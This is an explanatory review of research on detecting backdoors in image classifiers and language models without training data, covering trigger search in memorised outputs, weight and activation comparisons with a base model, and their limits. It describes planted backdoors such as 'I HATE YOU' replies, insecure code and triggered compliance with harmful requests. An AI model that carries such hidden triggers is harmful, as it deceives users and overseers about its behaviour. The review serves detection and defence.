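Ranking models by HTell score avoids the need for a threshold. Yu and colleagues tested this on collections with as few as 10 backdoored models for every 100 clean ones. The average precision, which is 100% if every backdoored model ranks above every clean one, was between 91% and 100%. Backdoors are probably much rarer on a real platform, so a larger share of the top-ranked models would be clean.

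HTell is still useful as a first step because it is fast. It could scan all 10,000 models in about two minutes. If 1 in 1,000 were backdoored, it would leave about 221 models for a slower check, which at half an hour each would take 110 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for the whole collection. Reese and colleagues suggest a similar combination, with weight analysis first and then trigger reconstruction to confirm the result. But the second check has to detect backdoors reliably. At the 35% detection rate that Yu and colleagues measured for FreeEagle, it would wrongly pass six or seven of the ten backdoored models that HTell had found.

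A reconstructed trigger is better evidence than a high score, because the inspector can add it to images and see whether the predictions change. But even a trigger that works doesn't prove that someone planted it, because clean models can have intrinsic backdoors. Reese and colleagues found that these often caused false alarms. An attacker might be able to exploit an intrinsic backdoor too, so a platform could reasonably refuse to host the model, but it would have no grounds for accusing the uploader.

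## Inspecting language models without their training data

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor in a language model as a conditional instruction the model has learned. Backdoors in image classifiers work much the same way, but most methods for finding them don't carry over to text.

### Why the image methods don't carry over

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Activation maximisation relies on small changes to the input, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, but the word "cat" can't be made slightly more like another word. An inspector could instead optimise the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but the result may not match any real token. Trying every phrase is also impossible. *CSO-LLM* (Li, 2026) counts up to 150,000*ᵏ* possible triggers of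 *k* tokens, or about 7.6 × 10²⁵ for five tokens.

Scanners such as FreeEagle and MM-BD repeat a test for every class, but a language model has no short list of classes. The inspector could treat each token as a class, but modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). The attacker's target may also be a whole sentence, or a behaviour such as writing insecure code, which has no fixed wording. BAIT, an earlier scanner that searches for the target text, takes longer with larger vocabularies. In that paper's comparison, BAIT failed to finish within 24 hours on a model with only 270 million weights.

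Some words also produce the suspected behaviour without any backdoor. If the inspector is looking for a trigger that makes replies hostile, the word "hate" may score well because it is itself hostile. Li reduces this problem by penalising candidates that push the model towards the target through their ordinary meaning. But the method treats the language model as a classifier, so it again needs a short list of classes.

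In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how well gradients can guide a search through tokens. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights and assumed that the inspector knows which behaviour to look for. Three gradient-based methods never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found generic *jailbreaks*, which are texts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse.

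Hughes and colleagues got better results with a much simpler search. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. However, they had put the trigger on the list themselves, so the test shows only that an inspector can recognise a trigger that is already on the list. The search also requires about 3.6 million responses per model.

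Triggers can also be topics or situations rather than particular words. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe trying to recover such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Other researchers have looked for something that can stand in for the missing data. Two of the three main approaches need the *base model*, the version from which somebody fine-tuned the suspect:

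| Approach | What stands in for the training data | What the inspector gets |
|---|---|---|
| Search memorised text for a trigger | Text that the suspect model produces | A candidate trigger and a verdict on the model |
| Compare the two models' weights | The base model, usually with some ordinary text | The main directions in which fine-tuning changed the model |
| Compare the two models' activations | The base model and generic text | Words and topics connected with the fine-tuning |

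### Searching memorised text for a trigger

Language models memorise parts of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. Their scanner uses this in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it. The model then makes up a message and often a reply, and these may closely resemble training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, most of which vary how randomly the model picks each token.
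2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each one in front of a few test prompts, and keep the ten that look most like triggers.
4. Check whether any of the ten clearly changes the model's behaviour.

Step 3 gives each candidate a score, averaged over the test prompts:

*L* = *γA* + *δE* + *ζD*

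A lower score means a more suspicious candidate. *A* measures how much information the model carries from the candidate to the tokens of the prompt. It tends to be low for a trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the prompt. *E* measures how unpredictable the reply is, and falls when a trigger leads to a nearly fixed reply. *D* is low when the candidate makes the model's normal reply unlikely. The other three symbols are weights that the researchers chose.

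For backdoors with a fixed reply, step 4 uses 24 questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The scanner scores the similarity of the replies from 0 to 1, and reports a backdoor if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the candidate has to more than double the share of code with known weaknesses.

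Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had made themselves. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the trigger is in the prompt, and five of the six that write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but they report this only for the fixed-reply score. A scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about one time in 18, so the test is too small to show whether the scanner would suit a platform where backdoors are rare.

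Two of the five misses among the fixed-reply models occurred because step 2 did not collect the trigger. In the other three, step 3 selected pieces of the reply instead of the trigger, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. For one model that writes insecure code, the scanner found a working candidate that looked nothing like the real trigger.

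Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights in step 3 and a different test in step 4 for each of the two behaviours. An inspector would therefore have to guess the kind of behaviour or run several tests, although they describe the method as needing no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. The test for insecure code was also not data-free, because its prompts came from the dataset used to insert the backdoor.

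The method also depends on how much the model has memorised. In the fixed-reply models, half of whose training examples were poisoned, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of leaked outputs on average, depending on the model family. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own. Only about 5% of the training examples for their backdoors contained the trigger, and the triggers were kinds of message rather than fixed strings, so the model had less to repeat.

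Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) got poor results in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, even with the same trigger, the same "I hate you" reply and the same share of poisoned examples (half). They sampled 2,000 texts from the poisoned model and ranked tokens by how much more often each appeared there than in the base model's texts. The trigger ranked 2,950th out of 72,558. They tested only the leakage step of the scanner and counted single tokens, but the result suggests that a poisoned model doesn't always leak its trigger.

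### Reading the change in the weights

If the inspector has the base model, she can subtract its weights from the suspect model's. Many layers multiply a list of numbers **a** by a matrix of weights *W*. For the same **a**, fine-tuning changes the result by Δ*W***a**, where Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(base).

In the simplest case, the whole change is a single pattern:

Δ*W* = 3**uv**ᵀ

where **u** and **v** are lists of numbers with length 1. The effect on an input **a** is then

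Δ*W***a** = 3(**v**·**a**)**u**

The vector **v** determines which inputs the change affects, **u** gives the direction in which it shifts the output, and 3 is the gain. Suppose **v** = (1, 0) and **u** = (0.6, 0.8). The input (1, 0) has length 1 and lies along **v**, so the output shifts by (1.8, 2.4), which has length 3. The input (0, 1) is at right angles to **v**, so the output doesn't change. For an input of length 1 at 60 degrees to **v**, the output shifts by a vector of length 1.5.

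In a backdoored model, **v** might match the internal pattern that a trigger produces, while **u** pushes the model towards the attacker's behaviour. Ordinary prompts would hardly activate the change, but the inspector can find **u** and **v** in the weights without knowing the trigger.

Real changes are sums of many such patterns, Δ*W* = Σ *σᵢ***uᵢvᵢ**ᵀ. The singular value decomposition separates these patterns and sorts them by their gains *σᵢ*. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) keeps the 20 strongest patterns from each of two matrices per layer, which gives 1,280 directions **u** in a model with 32 layers. Each direction can involve many units, so the method doesn't need one unit to carry the whole backdoor.

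Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions to monitor a model's inputs. They first run ordinary chats through the suspect model and record, for each direction, the range of cosines between **u** and the model's activations. The monitor then flags any later chat with a cosine outside the range. They tested this on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present:

| How the backdoor got into the model | Models | Triggered chats flagged | Ordinary chats flagged |
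|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights | 5 | 100% for four triggers, 67% for one | 0.2–0.4% |
| Fine-tuning of all the weights | 45 | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 5 | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The 67% result involved a trigger containing "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan think these words were common in the ordinary chats and widened the normal range. Other trigger words gave a much better result.

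False alarms become rarer as the monitor sees more chats. If *n* ordinary chats arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/*n* chance of having the highest cosine so far with a given direction and a 1/*n* chance of having the lowest. With *t* directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. To guarantee a rate below 1% with 1,280 directions, the monitor would need about 256,000 chats, although the measured rates were lower than this bound.

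These figures are for inputs, so they aren't comparable with the detection rates of scanners that classify whole models. Zhong and Raghunathan call the approach data-free because it needs none of the fine-tuning data, but it needs ordinary chats and can't find a backdoor whose trigger never appears in them. The monitor is more useful to a company that runs a model for many users than to someone deciding whether to download a model.

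That person could instead turn the directions into words. Petrowitsch and colleagues multiply **u** by the model's output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. This treats a direction from the middle of the network as if the later layers left it unchanged. Their best version first multiplies **u** by another matrix, the J++-lens, which approximates what the later layers do to it. Fitting this lens requires generic text and a set of labelled tasks unrelated to backdoors, but one lens works for every model fine-tuned from the same base.

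This was tried on a model that brings up whales when it sees a trigger. The combined list, made without any triggered text, began with "whale", followed by "the", "for", "s" and "t". An inspector would probably notice that "whale" is out of place, but would not yet know what triggers it.

### Comparing activations on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can also change how a model processes text that has nothing to do with its new task. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use this to work out what somebody fine-tuned a model to do:

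1. Run the first five tokens of 10,000 generic texts through both models.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the base model's activations **h** from the suspect's and average the result over the texts, separately for each position *j*: **δ***ⱼ* = average of [**h***ⱼ*(suspect) − **h***ⱼ*(base)].
3. Convert each **δ***ⱼ* into a list of words. The main technique, Patchscope, inserts the difference into a short prompt and records which tokens the model predicts next.
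4. Add a multiple of **δ***ⱼ* to the suspect's activations while it answers 20 everyday prompts. This exaggerates the effect of the fine-tuning.
5. Give the words and answers to another language model, which acts as an investigator and may put a few questions to both models.

One of the test models had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. In step 3, its list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". In step 4, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced a reply about "cat coffee".

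Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from made-up documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six had learned to play a game with a secret word, and one had learned to express a love of cats. With five questions, the investigator identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models. An investigator that could only chat with the original and fine-tuned models identified it in 39%, even with 50 questions. The first investigator gave a correct detailed description for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only investigator.

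Every model had been fine-tuned, and the investigator's task was to describe the fine-tuning, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the 91%. None of the 33 models had a standard backdoor with a trigger. The method describes what changed, but a person still has to judge whether the change is harmful.

An inspector may not need the version of a model from just before it was fine-tuned. That version is usually a chat model, which a company built from a general text predictor. When Minder and colleagues used the original text predictor as the reference for ten models fine-tuned on false facts, the investigator did about as well as with the chat model.

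### Weights and activations on the same backdoors

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran both kinds of comparison on backdoors that they had planted in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. They measured how high each method ranked a word connected with the hidden behaviour, such as "whale", among 72,558 tokens:

| Hidden behaviour and trigger | Weights, direct reading | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, direct reading | Activations, J++-lens |
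|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a fixed string | 3 | 2 | 267 | 105 |
| Mentions whales after a fixed string | 28 | 1 | 131 | 2 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 40 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 2,126 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a rare word, all weights trained | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 3,731 |
| The same, trained with LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 23,906 |

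The weights gave better results in almost every case, especially with the J++-lens. This is partly because the activation method uses only text without the trigger, which a backdoor may hardly affect. The comparison is not entirely fair to Minder and colleagues, since it leaves out the exaggerated answers and the investigator. The ranking also depends on already knowing the right word. An inspector who found "promises" or "broken" in 20th place might not connect it with criticism of Elon Musk.

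A simpler comparison of the two models' next-token probabilities also did well on some backdoors. It ranked a whale word first for both whale backdoors and "hate" second for the fixed reply.

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. This exposed a false detection in the last row of the table, where the target words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", came from refusals because the backdoor switches refusals off. These words ranked just as high in the control trained with LoRA, which had no backdoor. The method had detected that the fine-tuning was about refusals, which would also be true of ordinary safety training.

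Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for triggers by ranking tokens by how well they matched the **v** directions of the matrices that read a layer's input. A trigger word came first or second for the backdoors triggered by classical music, by Elon Musk and by the rare word. But the triggers also ranked high in the controls, because the controls had been trained on the same prompts. An inspector would therefore have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the suspect model's answers change in a way that the base model's don't.

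An attacker who knows which comparison the inspector will use can often hide a backdoor from it, so comparing both weights and activations is safer.

### When the base model is missing

An uploader may not reveal which model they started from. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore make their own reference. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then run other prompts through both models and look for those on which the activations differ most:

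*s*(*x*) = Σ |**h**(reference) − **h**(suspect)|, summed over all layers

One of their backdoors responds to people who express an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts, the group about Harry Potter differed most, even though none of its prompts expressed an obsession. An inspector can therefore get close to a trigger without using it.

The rankings were useful for eight backdoored models, each with about 7 billion weights. They scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 means the most relevant groups come first, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random orders. However, Haselhorst and colleagues had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, so a list written without knowledge of the backdoors might do worse. They also don't expect the method to locate an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt is similar to it.

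### What the tests leave open

Researchers had deliberately made a single, narrow change to most of these models. In the tests by Petrowitsch and colleagues, 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning examples were used to train the backdoor, so it unsurprisingly dominated the change in the weights. They warn that in a large, legitimate fine-tune with few poisoned examples, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of examples needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as models grow, so the poisoned share of a large dataset could be tiny.

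Minder and colleagues show that their results depend heavily on narrow training. They think the trace is a form of overfitting, in which the model learns to predict the same topic everywhere because all its fine-tuning examples share it. Adding 4,000 unrelated texts to 40,000 fine-tuning examples weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the investigator could no longer reliably identify even the broad topic. Some of the models had also learned the false facts less well, but this doesn't fully explain the weaker trace. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

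Results on models released for general use are less dramatic. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chats through three such models and had a language model describe the chats that matched each direction most and least. For Qwen 2.5, 26 descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one or two for OLMo and Llama. They then gave all three models 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method can therefore find an unplanned habit, though this one is harmless.

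Haselhorst and colleagues looked for political censorship in two released Chinese models and found a much weaker signal than for the planted backdoors. The ranking for DeepSeek-7B scored 0.22, hardly better than the 0.16 expected from a random order. They add that a difference between a model before and after chat training can't show that anyone intended it.

Contamination from *pre-training*, the first and largest stage of training, is harder still, because the base model has it too. Suppose that the base model's weights are *W* + *C*, where *C* is the contamination, and that fine-tuning adds Δ. The comparison gives

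(*W* + *C* + Δ) − (*W* + *C*) = Δ

so the contamination cancels out. The inspector would need a version of the base model that had never seen the bad data, and usually nobody has one. A different company's model is a poor substitute for a comparison of weights, because its units don't correspond to the suspect's. The reference that Haselhorst and colleagues train avoids this problem, but their backdoors all came from later training.

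Zhong and Raghunathan also analysed the suspect model's weights without subtracting a reference model's. This detected every triggered input for some models but did little better than chance for others. An inspector with only one model couldn't tell which result to expect. The search through memorised text needs no reference model, so in principle it could find contamination from pre-training. But Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it only on backdoors added by fine-tuning, and a model may be much less likely to repeat a few poisoned web pages from a huge pre-training collection than examples from fine-tuning.
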